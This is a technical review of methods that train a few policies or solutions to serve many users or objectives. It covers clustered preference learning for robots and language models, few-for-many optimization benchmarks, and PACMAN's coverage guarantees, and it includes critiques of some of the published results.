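With 50 labels per user, PREC grouped users better than the other methods did, especially when there were more groups. The silhouette score measures how well separated groups are, and its maximum is 1. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though that alternative had access to the true features. The alternatives estimate each user's preferences separately and then group the estimates, which works poorly when each user gives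 few labels.

Kim and colleagues then measured the users' average value, the average for the worst-served 30%, and Nash welfare (the geometric mean). With accurate labels, PREC with three or five policies had the highest average on all three measures for all four robots. It beat two methods that train one policy for everybody, one that trains a separate reward model for each user, and two that share a reward model but adapt it to each user. This pattern largely held when they corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

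They also removed parts of PREC to see which ones mattered. The table shows the results for two of the robots, averaged over runs with two, three and five policies.

| Version | Hopper, all users | Hopper, worst-served 30% | Walker2d, all users | Walker2d, worst-served 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PREC | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.577 | 0.481 |
| Without the leak | 0.747 | 0.553 | 0.551 | 0.364 |
| Without the shared encoder | 0.643 | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.425 |
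| Without either | 0.680 | 0.564 | 0.482 | 0.188 |

The leak mainly helped the worst-served users on Walker2d. On Hopper, the encoder mattered more, and the leak made results worse when the encoder was missing. The published results for Ant contain at least one error. They list a geometric mean of 0.421 and an average of 0.413 for the version without either part, but a geometric mean cannot exceed the average.

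### When fewer policies are better

If the designer knows the reward functions and can train policies perfectly, allowing more policies can never lower the best total. It can lower the total when the reward functions are estimated from a few labels. With 50 labels per user, a separate reward model for each user learns from only 50 labels, while a model shared by six similar users learns from 300. The shared model fits each user less exactly but has less random error.

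Kim and colleagues tested this trade-off on Hopper by varying the number of labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC generally did much better than separate policies. With 500, separate policies had the highest average value and Nash welfare. Limiting the number of policies can therefore be harmless when labels are scarce, and it lowers performance only when each user has given enough labels to train a good policy of their own.

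By contrast, a single policy trained on everyone's labels was among the best for the worst-served users when there were few labels, but it got much worse for them between 100 and 500 labels per user.

The study is much smaller in scale than Ivanov and Ben-Porat's, with 30 users and at most five policies. All 30 reward functions depend on the same three features, so a front method given those features would have only three objectives. The users are programs that follow a fixed rule, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots for later.

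### Clustered preferences in language models

Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models, where the feedback usually consists of choices between two answers. Standard training fits one reward model to everyone's choices. Suppose half the population chooses answer X over answer Y with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. The pooled choices split evenly, so the best single model gives both answers the same reward, even though each half strongly prefers one of them.

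*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such cases a single reward model has a minimum error that no amount of data can remove, and that this minimum grows as the groups' preferences move apart. The method learns several reward models from ordinary comparisons, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. A second stage adapts the router to a user's instructions or background. After each comparison, a reward model's weight rises if it predicted the choice well. For example, if two models start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the user's choice, the target weights become 2/3 and 1/3 at the simplest setting.

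This needs few examples per user, but it does not cap the number of policies, because every mixture of weights can define a different reward. *CARD* (2026) comes closer to k policies at one stage, where it groups users by their past writing and trains one small add-on to the language model for each group. But these add-ons are only a starting point for further personalisation, and *CARD* trains them on example texts instead of with reinforcement learning.

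The gains from grouping real people vary widely between studies. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) took 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and divided them into two groups. One reward model for everybody predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so the shared model had learned very little. Grouping added at most about one percentage point, and the researchers report no margins of error.

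Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, report much larger gains on data from the same source. Their method serves one user at a time and borrows data from users whose estimated preferences are similar. Loosening the similarity threshold reduces random error by adding more data, but it also adds users who want something different. With about 400 comparisons per user, the loss from choosing answers by the estimated preferences was close to zero, 86% lower than with the user's own data alone and 83% lower than with all users' data pooled.

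The two studies measure different things, which may explain much of the contrast. Shashidhar and colleagues test whether a model predicts people's actual choices. Liu and colleagues have no direct access to people's true preferences, so they fit a model to the full dataset and measure how closely a method with less data matches it. A method can do well on this measure even if the full model predicts individual choices poorly. Liu and colleagues also give each person their own estimate, so their result supports sharing data between similar users more than limiting the number of policies.

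Whether groups can be found depends on how the data were collected. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that choices between two answers may not be enough to separate hidden groups without further information. In the example with answers X and Y, one anonymous choice per person looks the same as if everyone had chosen at random. Two independent choices from each person on the same question would reveal the difference, because the two would match 82% of the time if the groups exist and 50% if everyone chooses at random. PREC can use this kind of information because each label is linked to the user who gave it.

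Groups may also change after training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cautions that group-based methods typically need stable, coherent groups, which people's preferences may not form. A user whose preferences change can switch to another of the k approved policies without a new review, as long as one suits them. If many users come to want something that none of the k policies offers, the designer has to train and review a new one.

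## Can a few solutions cover hundreds of objectives outside reinforcement learning?

Researchers in general optimization have tested the same capped problem with up to 1,024 objectives. In these studies, a solution is a list of numbers, such as the dimensions of a car body or the parameters of a model. A computer can usually calculate each objective exactly, without running episodes. The studies minimise $f_i(x)$, the loss of solution x on objective i. Reversing the sign of a policy's value turns it into a loss.

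### Adding up the best losses, or taking the largest

Sum-of-minimum optimization looks for the k solutions with the lowest average loss when each objective uses its best solution:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{1\le j\le k} f_i(x_j)$$

Apart from the sign and the division by n, this is the utilitarian objective. Ding and colleagues extend k-means clustering to optimize it, much as Ivanov and Ben-Porat's alternating method does for policies. Ding and colleagues also adapt k-means++, a rule for choosing well-separated starting points.

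In *Few for Many*, Lin and colleagues instead minimise the largest weighted loss that remains after each objective has used its best solution. They call this Tchebycheff set scalarization:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\; \max_{1\le i\le n}\; w_i\left(\min_{1\le j\le k} f_i(x_j) - f_i^*\right)$$

Here $f_i^*$ is the lowest loss any solution can achieve on objective i. With k = 1, the formula becomes the ordinary Tchebycheff scalarization for a single solution, and with equal weights it is close to the egalitarian objective.

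Both formulas contain a minimum over solutions, which makes them hard to optimize. Even if every $f_i$ is a simple bowl, the minimum of several bowls has several valleys, and gradient descent can settle in a poor one. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the minimum and the maximum with smooth versions:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\; \mu\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(m_i-f_i^*)}{\mu}\right), \qquad m_i=-\nu\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\left(-\frac{f_i(x_j)}{\nu}\right)$$

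The smooth minimum $m_i$ approaches the true minimum as ν shrinks, and the whole score approaches the Tchebycheff set score as both ν and μ shrink. The approximation error grows only with log n, as it does for a single solution, and with log k.

### Why a best set can contain a poor solution

At least one set that minimises the non-smooth Tchebycheff score contains only Pareto optimal solutions, but an algorithm may return another minimising set whose solutions are not all Pareto optimal. The score depends only on the worst-served objective, so a solution that serves other objectives can get worse without changing the score.

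Suppose there are three objectives, two solutions and equal weights, and every $f_i^*$ is zero. Suppose also that, for any two objectives, every solution has a loss of at least 4 on at least one of them. One of the two solutions has to serve two objectives, so no set can score below 4 (leaving out the common weight). Solutions with losses of (4, 4, 9) and (9, 9, 0) score exactly 4. So do (4, 4, 9) and (10, 10, 3), although (10, 10, 3) is worse than (9, 9, 0) on every objective.

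In the smooth version, every loss of every solution affects the score. With μ = ν = 1, the first pair scores 4.70 and the second 4.86, so optimizing the score favors the better pair. Lin and colleagues prove that if all weights are positive, any set with the best smooth score contains only Pareto optimal solutions, whatever the positive values of μ and ν. Gradient descent may still stop at a set that doesn't have the best score.

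The plain sum-of-minimum score has a milder form of the same problem. Replacing (9, 9, 0) with (10, 10, 0) doesn't change the lowest loss on any of the three objectives, so the sum stays the same even though (9, 9, 0) dominates (10, 10, 0).

### Matching objectives to solutions by transport

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Multi-Solution Transport*, assign objectives with a method from logistics. Their algorithm, MosT, treats the objectives as suppliers and the solutions as warehouses with limited room. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers $\Gamma_{ij}$ that give the weight of objective i in training solution j. MosT chooses the plan that solves

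$$\min_{\Gamma}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Gamma_{ij}\,f_i(x_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j}\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1n,\;\; \sum_{i}\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1k$$

The first constraint gives every objective the same total weight, so none is ignored, and the second gives every solution the same total weight. MosT also adds a term that favors concentrating each objective's weight on one solution.

Suppose four objectives have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 under one solution and 2, 3, 4 and 1 under another. The first three have lower losses under the first solution, but only two objectives can be assigned to it. The assignment with the lowest total loss moves the first objective to the second solution, because its loss rises by only 1.

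MosT then holds the plan fixed and updates each solution with MGDA, which is designed to improve every objective with a positive weight in that solution's column. After one or more steps, MosT computes a new plan from the new losses. Li and colleagues prove that with smooth objectives and exact gradients, the average squared length of the update directions shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. The updates therefore approach zero, but the solutions are not guaranteed to be optimal.

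Equal shares keep one solution from taking over all the objectives early in training, but they work badly when groups differ in size. If 90 of 100 users want one behaviour and ten want another, splitting the users equally between two solutions puts 40 of the majority with the minority. MosT therefore relaxes the second constraint later in training, so that objectives can be assigned more freely to the solutions that suit them best. This schedule improved performance by over 2%.

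Li and colleagues tested MosT on federated learning, in which many devices train shared models without pooling their data. Each device's loss was one objective, and each device then used whichever model did best on its own validation data. On the hardest of three synthetic datasets, with 30 devices, MosT averaged 84.3% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the best baseline. On handwritten characters from 206 devices, MosT averaged 81.2% and the best baseline 80.1%.

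In another test, three trained prompts for a language model served 128 training questions, each with its own loss. On three language tasks, accuracy on new questions was 2.9 to 5.2 percentage points higher than the best baseline's. A new question has no known loss to guide the choice of prompt, so Li and colleagues had to train a separate dispatcher to choose one. A deployed set of policies would need something similar for new users with unknown reward functions.

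### Tests with 128 and 1,024 objectives

Lin and colleagues ran a larger comparison on random convex quadratic functions. Each solution was a list of ten numbers. Each function had its minimum of zero at a different point, so reaching zero on every function would take about as many solutions as functions. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Method | Worst loss, n = 128, k = 5 | Average loss, n = 128, k = 5 | Worst loss, n = 1,024, k = 10 | Average loss, n = 1,024, k = 10 |
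|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums with random weights | 4.17 | 0.71 | 4.16 | 1.00 |
| Sum-of-minimum | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.78 | 0.08 |
| Tchebycheff set | 0.49 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 0.14 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff set | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The smooth Tchebycheff method had the lowest worst loss in all 12 combinations of n and k. It also had a lower average loss than sum-of-minimum in ten of them, even though sum-of-minimum is designed to minimize the average. Lin and colleagues suggest that sum-of-minimum gets stuck with objectives assigned to the wrong solutions, as k-means often does with data points and clusters.

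The worst loss depended heavily on the amount of smoothing, μ. With 1,024 objectives and five solutions, it was 4.55 when μ was fixed at 10 and 1.20 when μ was fixed at 0.1. Starting μ at 1 and gradually lowering it to about 0.05 reduced the worst loss to 0.99. Heavy smoothing at the start probably helps the solutions spread out before they specialize in particular objectives.

More objectives required more solutions. With five solutions, the smooth method's worst loss rose from 0.19 for 128 objectives to 0.99 for 1,024. Reducing the worst loss for 1,024 objectives to 0.23 took 20 solutions.

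In Lin and colleagues' test, the method's computing time hardly changed, from 58 seconds for 128 objectives to 63 for 1,024, because it needs only the gradient of a single score. MosT took 5,500 seconds with 128 objectives and could not finish 1,024 in a reasonable time. It uses MGDA, which needs a separate gradient for each objective and solution, or 5,120 per step for 1,024 objectives and five solutions. In Li and colleagues' own test with 206 devices, however, MosT took only 7% longer than a weighted sum. They used shortcuts, such as running MGDA on only part of the network, so the gap in Lin and colleagues' test may partly reflect the implementation.

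These results show that n alone does not make the capped problem intractable, but the test functions are highly structured. A quadratic function of ten variables has only 66 coefficients, so all 1,024 objectives are combinations of the same 66 features. Each solution is only ten numbers, so the Pareto front has at most ten dimensions. The weighted-sum baseline is also weak, because random weights over 128 objectives probably produce five similar compromises. A stronger baseline would find the best solution for each objective separately and then select five.

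### Fitting a thousand data points with a few models

In the regression tests, each of 1,000 data points was an objective, and its loss was the squared prediction error plus a small penalty on large parameters. Lin and colleagues generated the data from k hidden linear models with added noise, then used each method to look for k models such that at least one fit each point. The table shows the results at the lowest noise level.

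| Models k | Sum-of-minimum, worst | Sum-of-minimum, average | Smooth Tchebycheff set, worst | Smooth Tchebycheff set, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.19 | 2.10 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

With five models, sum-of-minimum had a much better average, while the smooth Tchebycheff method had only a slightly better worst case. The same was true at the two higher noise levels. When small neural networks replaced the linear models, sum-of-minimum had the better average in five of 12 comparisons. That count is uncertain because the published table repeats some results under different settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that when a network gets stuck, training cannot reduce the high loss on some points, and these points then dominate the Tchebycheff score.

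Neither method came close to recovering the hidden linear models. The published formula gives those models an average loss of about 0.055, including the penalty, while the best average in the table is 0.17. A good set of k models existed in every test, and k was set correctly, so the remaining loss comes mainly from the methods' failure to find that set.

### Evolving k solutions without gradients

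Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Few-for-Many Optimization*, published in January, minimise the sum of best losses without gradients. Their algorithm, SoM-EMOA, keeps a population of exactly k solutions, plus an archive of the best solution found so far for each objective. In each generation it does the following:

1. It picks one parent at random from the population.
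2. It picks an objective, favouring those on which the archive is furthest ahead of the population, and takes the archive's best solution for it as the other parent.
3. It combines the two parents, with random changes, into a new solution.
4. It adds the new solution to the population and removes whichever of the k + 1 solutions the set can best do without.

Shang and colleagues ran tests with 25 to 100 objectives, five or ten solutions, and 60,000 evaluations per run. Unlike Ivanov and Ben-Porat, they also compared searching for k solutions directly with selecting k from an approximate Pareto set. For the selection, they ran standard algorithms such as NSGA-II, which approximates the front with a population of 600, and greedily picked k solutions from the result. The table shows total losses for 100 objectives and five solutions. CluSO is an older method that also searches directly.

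| Test problem | NSGA-II, then greedy selection | CluSO | SoM-EMOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each objective has its own optimum (DC-MaTS1) | −50.2 | −63.1 | −69.3 |
| Objectives derived from three others (DTLZ2) | 10.35 | 18.97 | 10.32 |
| Objectives derived from three others (WFG1) | 21.3 | 73.4 | 18.5 |

On the first problem, both direct methods clearly beat selection. On the other two, every objective is a Tchebycheff scalarization of the same three base objectives, with different weights. The underlying front is so small that NSGA-II can cover it well, and selection came within 0.4% of SoM-EMOA on DTLZ2. Selection also did far better than CluSO on both of these problems, so searching directly doesn't always give a better result.

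SoM-EMOA had the best result in 51 of the 52 cases with five solutions. Shang and colleagues don't report the best five solutions in each NSGA-II population, so we can't tell whether the gaps arise because the populations lack good candidates or because greedy selection chooses poorly among them. The large gap on the first problem probably comes from a lack of good candidates, since 600 solutions cover very little of a front for 100 unrelated objectives.

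The archive contributed most to SoM-EMOA's results. On the first problem with 50 objectives, the total was −39.4 for the full algorithm, −37.7 when it picked archive members at random, and −27.4 without an archive. The method returns only k solutions but stores up to n during the search.

### Quality-diversity search as a problem with many objectives

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that are all good but behave differently. A designer might want efficient walking robots at many different speeds. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, turned this into a capped problem in February. They pick a large number of target behaviours $b_i$, and define one objective for each:

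$$f_i(x) = -q(x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b(x)-b_i\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

Here q(x) is the solution's quality, b(x) describes its behaviour, and γ sets how quickly the credit fades with distance from the target. With γ = 1, a robot with a quality of 0.8 and a speed of 2 scores −0.8 for a target speed of 2 and −0.29 for a target of 3. Ivanov and Ben-Porat's speed rewards have almost the same form, but they fall to exactly zero.

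A few solutions then have to cover all the targets, which could number 10,000. Lin, Guo and colleagues compare the sum-of-minimum and Tchebycheff set scores, each with and without smoothing, against eight existing quality-diversity methods. The table includes the strongest of these, SQUAD. The QD score divides the space of behaviours into cells and sums the quality of the best solution in each occupied cell. The diversity score is the average quality multiplied by the effective number of distinct solutions.

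| Method | Circles, QD score (thousands) | Circles, diversity score | Generated images, QD score (thousands) | Generated images, diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAD | 5.09 | 457 | 13.4 | 177 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff set | 5.68 | 320 | 7.4 | 100 |
| Smooth sum-of-minimum | 5.63 | 319 | 6.3 | 57 |
| Sum-of-minimum | 5.31 | 109 | −10.7 | 0 |
| Tchebycheff set | 0.06 | 60 | −10.5 | 0 |

In the first task, the program arranges coloured circles to reproduce a picture. In the second, it searches an image generator for pictures that match a text prompt but differ in two attributes. Results were also mixed on a harder version of the second task, with seven attributes. Both smooth methods had higher QD scores than SQUAD, about 3.0 thousand compared with 2.55 thousand, but their diversity scores were below 20, while SQUAD's was 151. On an artificial benchmark with behaviour spaces of 8 and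 16 dimensions, they had the best diversity scores.

The importance of smoothing is much clearer than the ranking against SQUAD. In the circles task, the non-smooth Tchebycheff method produced almost identical solutions, probably because the worst-served target is far from all of them. Its objective is nearly flat around those solutions, so it gives the algorithm no direction to move in.

### What carries over to policies

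The smooth Tchebycheff set score could be applied to reinforcement learning quite directly. Its gradient for solution j is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,s_{ij}\,\nabla f_i(x_j), \qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\exp(-f_i(x_j)/\nu)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\exp(-f_i(x_l)/\nu)}$$

The factor $u_i$ is larger for objectives that the whole set serves badly, and $s_{ij}$ is solution j's share of objective i. If a user's losses under two policies are 2 and 3 and ν = 1, the shares are 73% and 27%. Each policy could therefore train on one weighted sum of the rewards, using a standard algorithm such as PPO. The shares would play the same role as the learned assignment probabilities in Ivanov and Ben-Porat's second algorithm, but the shares depend on how good each policy is for the user, while the learned probabilities depend on how fast the policy is improving.

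None of these optimization studies trains policies by trial and error, and Lin, Guo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work. Every $f_i^*$ was known to be zero in the convex tests, but finding these values for policies could take n separate training runs. Peaked rewards would add another difficulty. In the speed tasks, the smooth Tchebycheff score would give the most weight to the users who get nothing from any policy, and their rewards provide almost no gradient.

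Noise also affects the two scores differently. Suppose 1,000 users are equally well served, and each user's estimated value has an independent, normally distributed error. The user who appears worst served will look about 3.2 standard errors worse off than they are, and a maximum over users would direct training towards that user. In a sum over users, most of the errors cancel.

*Few-for-Many Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies noisy values in bandit problems, which are simpler than reinforcement learning but closer to it than the other work in this section. A bandit problem has a fixed list of options, called arms, and each trial of an arm returns a random reward. In this paper, each trial returns n rewards at once, just as one episode of a policy can be scored for every user. The learner has to find the few arms with the smallest worst-case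 weighted shortfall.

If the designer has already divided the objectives into groups, the algorithm looks for one arm per group. It tries the remaining arms until every estimate is accurate to within some margin, and calculates the lowest and highest loss that each arm could have. It discards an arm if even its lowest possible loss is above another arm's highest, then halves the margin and repeats. For A arms and a failure probability of δ, the number of trials is at most of order

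$$\sigma^2\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{1}{\Delta_a^2}\,\log\frac{A\,n}{\delta}$$

up to other logarithmic factors. Here σ measures the noise, and $\Delta_a$ measures how hard it is to settle whether arm a matters. With 50 arms and δ = 0.05, going from 3 to 1,000 objectives raises the logarithm from 8.0 to 13.8. The total can grow faster than this if the added objectives make some arms nearly tie.

If the designer sets only the number of arms to choose, the algorithm compares whole sets of arms, and even choosing five arms from 50 gives 2.1 million possible sets. Each trial of an arm still provides data on every set that contains it, but comparing the sets quickly takes too much computation. Both algorithms also choose from a fixed list, so they could help a designer select from existing policies but do not create new ones.

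The number of evaluations SoM-EMOA needs may be manageable in reinforcement learning. If each of its 60,000 evaluations were one robot episode of 1,000 steps, the total would be 60 million steps, compared with 100 million in Ivanov and Ben-Porat's largest test. But one episode gives only a noisy estimate, and averaging ten episodes per evaluation would take 600 million steps. A policy network also has thousands of parameters, far more than the 100 or fewer numbers in each SoM-EMOA solution.

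Policies also determine the data they learn from. In the regression tests, every model can be checked against all 1,000 points at every step, however bad its predictions are. A policy produces data only about its own behaviour, so a better formula for dividing users among policies would not remove the exploration problem that Ivanov and Ben-Porat encountered in the half-cheetah task.

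## What guarantees that a small set of policies is enough?

A set of policies that serves today's users well may not suit the users who arrive next year. Ge and colleagues designed PACMAN for this case. It trains k policies on a sample of tasks, each with its own reward function, so a task here corresponds to a user. Their theory bounds the share of future tasks for which at least one of the policies works well. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues consider the case where everyone will share one policy, but nobody has decided how much fairness should count. They look for a small set of policies that includes a good choice however that is decided.

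### Covering most users

Let $V_i^*$ be the best value that any policy can give task i. A set S of policies covers the task if one of them comes within ε of that value. S is an (ε, 1 − δ)-cover if it covers a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\Pr_i\left[\,\max_{\pi\in S} V_i(\pi)\;\ge\; V_i^*-\varepsilon\,\right]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

PACMAN fixes k and ε and tries to make δ as small as possible.

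Covering most tasks takes far fewer policies than covering all of them. Suppose users' target speeds follow a normal distribution, and each policy satisfies everyone whose target is within a tenth of a standard deviation of its speed. Twenty policies can cover 95% of users and 33 can cover 99.9%, but no finite number covers everyone, because the distribution has no upper or lower limit. A sample of users also could not confirm full coverage, since it may contain none of the rarest users.

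The goal also differs from maximising total value. Take the five target speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, and suppose each task's value falls by 1 for every unit of error. Two policies can keep the total loss to 20, the minimum, if one runs at 100 and the other anywhere from 12 to 20. At most two tasks are then within 1 of their targets. Speeds of 11 and 21 bring four tasks within 1 but raise the total loss to 83, of which 79 comes from the target of 100.

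Whether that is an improvement depends on who the outlier is. The conference slides for *Learning Policy Committee for Personalized MDPs* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) describe the goal as near-optimality for individuals, but the guarantee concerns a randomly drawn individual. A set that covers 95% of users can leave a minority that makes up 4% of the population entirely uncovered, and the score does not measure how badly the uncovered users do.

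### When two users can share a policy

PACMAN describes each task by a vector of parameters, θ, such as a target speed and direction. It groups these vectors before training any policies, so it needs only k training runs. Ivanov and Ben-Porat's alternating method regroups users throughout training.

Grouping by parameters makes sense if tasks with similar parameters can share a policy. Suppose tasks i and j have the same transitions, and no parameter differs between them by more than τ. Suppose also that their rewards for the same state and action differ by at most Lτ, where L measures how quickly rewards change with the parameters. Over steps 0 to h, replacing one reward function with the other changes any policy's return by at most

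$$D = L\tau\left(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^h\right) = L\tau\,\frac{1-\gamma^{h+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

Let $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ be the best policies for the two tasks. Then

$$V_i(\pi_i)\;\le\; V_j(\pi_i)+D\;\le\; V_j(\pi_j)+D\;\le\; V_i(\pi_j)+2D$$

The first and last steps swap the reward functions, and the middle step holds because $\pi_j$ is the best policy for task j. Using task j's policy on task i therefore loses at most 2D. Barreto and colleagues' bound for successor features has the same form, but this bound does not require rewards to be linear in the parameters.

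The bound is weak when rewards are sharply peaked. In Ivanov and Ben-Porat's speed tasks, the reward falls from 1 to 0 over a twentieth of the range of targets, so L is 20 if speeds are measured as fractions of that range. Ten evenly spaced policies put every user within 0.05 of one of them. The bound on the loss is then twice the largest possible return (2 × 20 × 0.05 = 2), which is useless. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% requires τ = 0.0025, which takes 200 policies.

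In the experiments, PACMAN trains each policy on the summed rewards of all the tasks closest to a representative point. If those tasks are all within τ of that point, any two of them are within 2τ of each other, and the same argument gives a loss of at most 4D. Including a distant task in the group weakens the guarantee for the others.

Two tasks can rank policies differently and still share the same best policy. For example, if three actions earn (3, 2, 1) on one task and (3, 1, 2) on another, the first action is best for both. One policy is then enough, so Ge and colleagues are not quite right to state that, apart from a few technical exceptions, two policies always beat one if two tasks rank policies differently.

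### Why choosing the groups is hard

The remaining problem is to place k representative points so that as many tasks as possible lie within a distance τ of at least one of them. With many parameters, this is hard even for a single point.

Ge and colleagues prove this by turning each node of a network into a task, with one parameter per node. Task i has the value 0 for parameter i. For any other parameter j, it has the value 1.5τ if nodes i and j are connected and 2.5τ if they are not. A single point can be within τ of two tasks only if the tasks differ by at most 2τ on every parameter, which happens exactly when their nodes are connected. A point within τ of ten tasks therefore identifies ten nodes that are all connected to each other.

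Finding the largest group of mutually connected nodes is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee coverage within a factor of $n^{1-t}$ of the best, for any fixed t above 0. With n = 1,000 and t = 0.1, that factor is about 500, the ratio between covering 1,000 tasks and covering two.

### Greedy intersection and its alternative

The proof uses as many parameters as tasks. With only a few parameters, the greedy intersection algorithm finds good representatives:

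1. Around each task, it marks every point within τ. This region is an interval for one parameter and a box for several.
2. For each parameter, it sorts the tasks and lists the groups whose intervals overlap.
3. It tries every combination of one list per parameter and keeps the one with the most tasks in common.
4. It places a representative where those tasks' boxes overlap, removes the tasks, and repeats until it has k representatives.

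For the five speeds with τ = 1, the intervals around 10 and 12 meet at 11, and those around 20 and 22 meet at 21. A simpler algorithm that uses only existing tasks as representatives would miss both points, and each speed in the list would cover only its own task.

The published pseudocode can break the guarantee because it places the representative at the average of the covered tasks, which may lie outside the overlap. For speeds of 10, 10.2, 10.4 and 12, the average is 10.65, which is more than 1 away from 12. The midpoint of the range, 11, is within 1 of all four.

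Step 3 is the expensive one. With n tasks and d parameters, there can be about $n^d$ combinations, which for 100 tasks is 10,000 with two parameters and 10¹⁰⁰ with 50. For larger problems, Ge and colleagues use gradient descent on a smoother objective:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k,\,w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\;\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}\,\lVert\theta_j-\theta_i\rVert_\infty-\tau\right)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is a representative and $\theta_i$ is a task. The distance between them is the largest difference in any single parameter. The shares $s_{ij}$ come from a softmax over the learned numbers w and assign each task to the representatives. A task adds nothing to the total if its average distance to the representatives is at most τ.

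If k representatives can cover every task, the best solutions of this objective are exactly the full covers. If they can't, a poor cover may score better than a good one, because the penalty grows with distance. For the five speeds, representatives at 11 and 21 have a penalty of 78, all from the task at 100. Representatives at 16 and 100 have a penalty of 16, but they cover one task instead of four. The smoother objective is therefore sensitive to outliers, which coverage was meant to prevent. Starting from the greedy solution, as in the robot tests, may keep the search near a better cover.

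### How many training tasks the guarantee needs

Let C* be the largest share of tasks that any k representatives could cover. The main theorem considers n tasks drawn at random, with

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{9\log(5/\alpha)}{2\beta^2}$$

With probability at least 1 − α, the greedy intersection algorithm then covers at least

$$\left(1-\tfrac1e\right)\left(C^*-k\beta\right)$$

of all future tasks. The first factor is the usual price of greedy selection, and kβ allows for sampling error. The lemma on shared policies turns this coverage of parameters into coverage in terms of value, if training finds a near-optimal policy for each representative.

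For α = β = 0.05, the theorem requires about 8,300 tasks. The experiments used 100 training tasks for each simulated robot, which gives β of about 0.46 when α = 0.05. With three policies, the sampling term is then 1.37, so the lower bound on coverage is negative. It becomes positive only at 187 tasks. The table assumes that full coverage is possible (C* = 1) and that α = 0.05.

| Training tasks | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
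|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | none | none | none |
| 8,300 | 60% | 54% | 32% | none |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 62% | 60% | 49% |

The number of tasks needed grows with k², so the theorem is of little use when the cap on the number of policies is as large as the 50 in Ivanov and Ben-Porat's largest test.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the proof estimates coverage by applying Hoeffding's inequality to regions that the algorithm chose using the same sample. The inequality limits how far a sample average strays from the true average, but it requires the regions to be fixed before sampling. The usual fix would make the required number of tasks grow with the number of parameters.

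A designer can get a stronger guarantee by testing the finished policies on new tasks. If the policies cover 90 of 100 such tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 78% on coverage of the population with 95% confidence, whatever the values of k and d. But checking coverage requires knowing, or at least bounding, the best achievable value for each test task.

### Matching a new user to a policy

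If a new user's parameters are known, the simplest choice is the policy with the nearest representative. Otherwise, PACMAN runs each of the k policies for m episodes on the new task and picks the one with the highest average return. If the set covers the task, the chosen policy comes within ε + b of the best value with probability at least 1 − α, provided that

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{32\,h\,(H+1)^2\log(4/\alpha)}{(b-2H)^2}$$

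Here h is the episode length, and H is an upper bound on how much the starting state can affect a policy's total reward. The extra loss b must be larger than 2H. The theorem also assumes that each policy's long-run average reward does not depend on the starting state.

If an episode has 200 steps with rewards of at most 1, and H = 1, b = 20 and α = 0.05, the formula requires 347 episodes per policy, or about 1,040 for three policies. This does not depend on the number of states or actions. However, the proof compares only the two best policies, and allowing for errors in all k estimates would add a term of order log k.

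Hundreds of trials are reasonable for a simulated robot but not for a patient choosing an insulin policy. They may also be unnecessary. If all users share the same transitions and the new user's reward function is known, the designer can score recordings of each policy with that reward function. The designer needs new trials when the reward function is unknown or the transitions differ.

### How PACMAN performed

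Ge and colleagues tested three policies (k = 3) on two simulated robots, a half-cheetah with different target speeds and a humanoid with different target directions. For each robot, they drew 100 training and 100 test tasks from a mixture of five normal distributions. PACMAN trained each policy with VariBAD, a method that learns to adapt to a new task from experience. The table gives returns on new tasks after brief further training. The cheetah's rewards are penalties, so a return of zero would be perfect.

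| Method | Half-cheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating method (Ivanov and Ben-Porat) | −325 | 947 |
| RL² | −314 | 946 |
| AMAGO | −279 | 1,533 |
| VariBAD alone | −138 | 1,706 |
| PACMAN | −54 | 2,087 |

PACMAN clearly beats the alternating method, but much of the improvement comes from VariBAD. On the half-cheetah, a single VariBAD policy already closes 69% of the gap between the two methods because, unlike a fixed policy, it can adjust its speed to the task. The improvement from VariBAD alone (−138) to PACMAN (−54) is therefore the fairest evidence for grouping. PACMAN would also give a regulator more to review, because each of its three policies can behave differently for different users.

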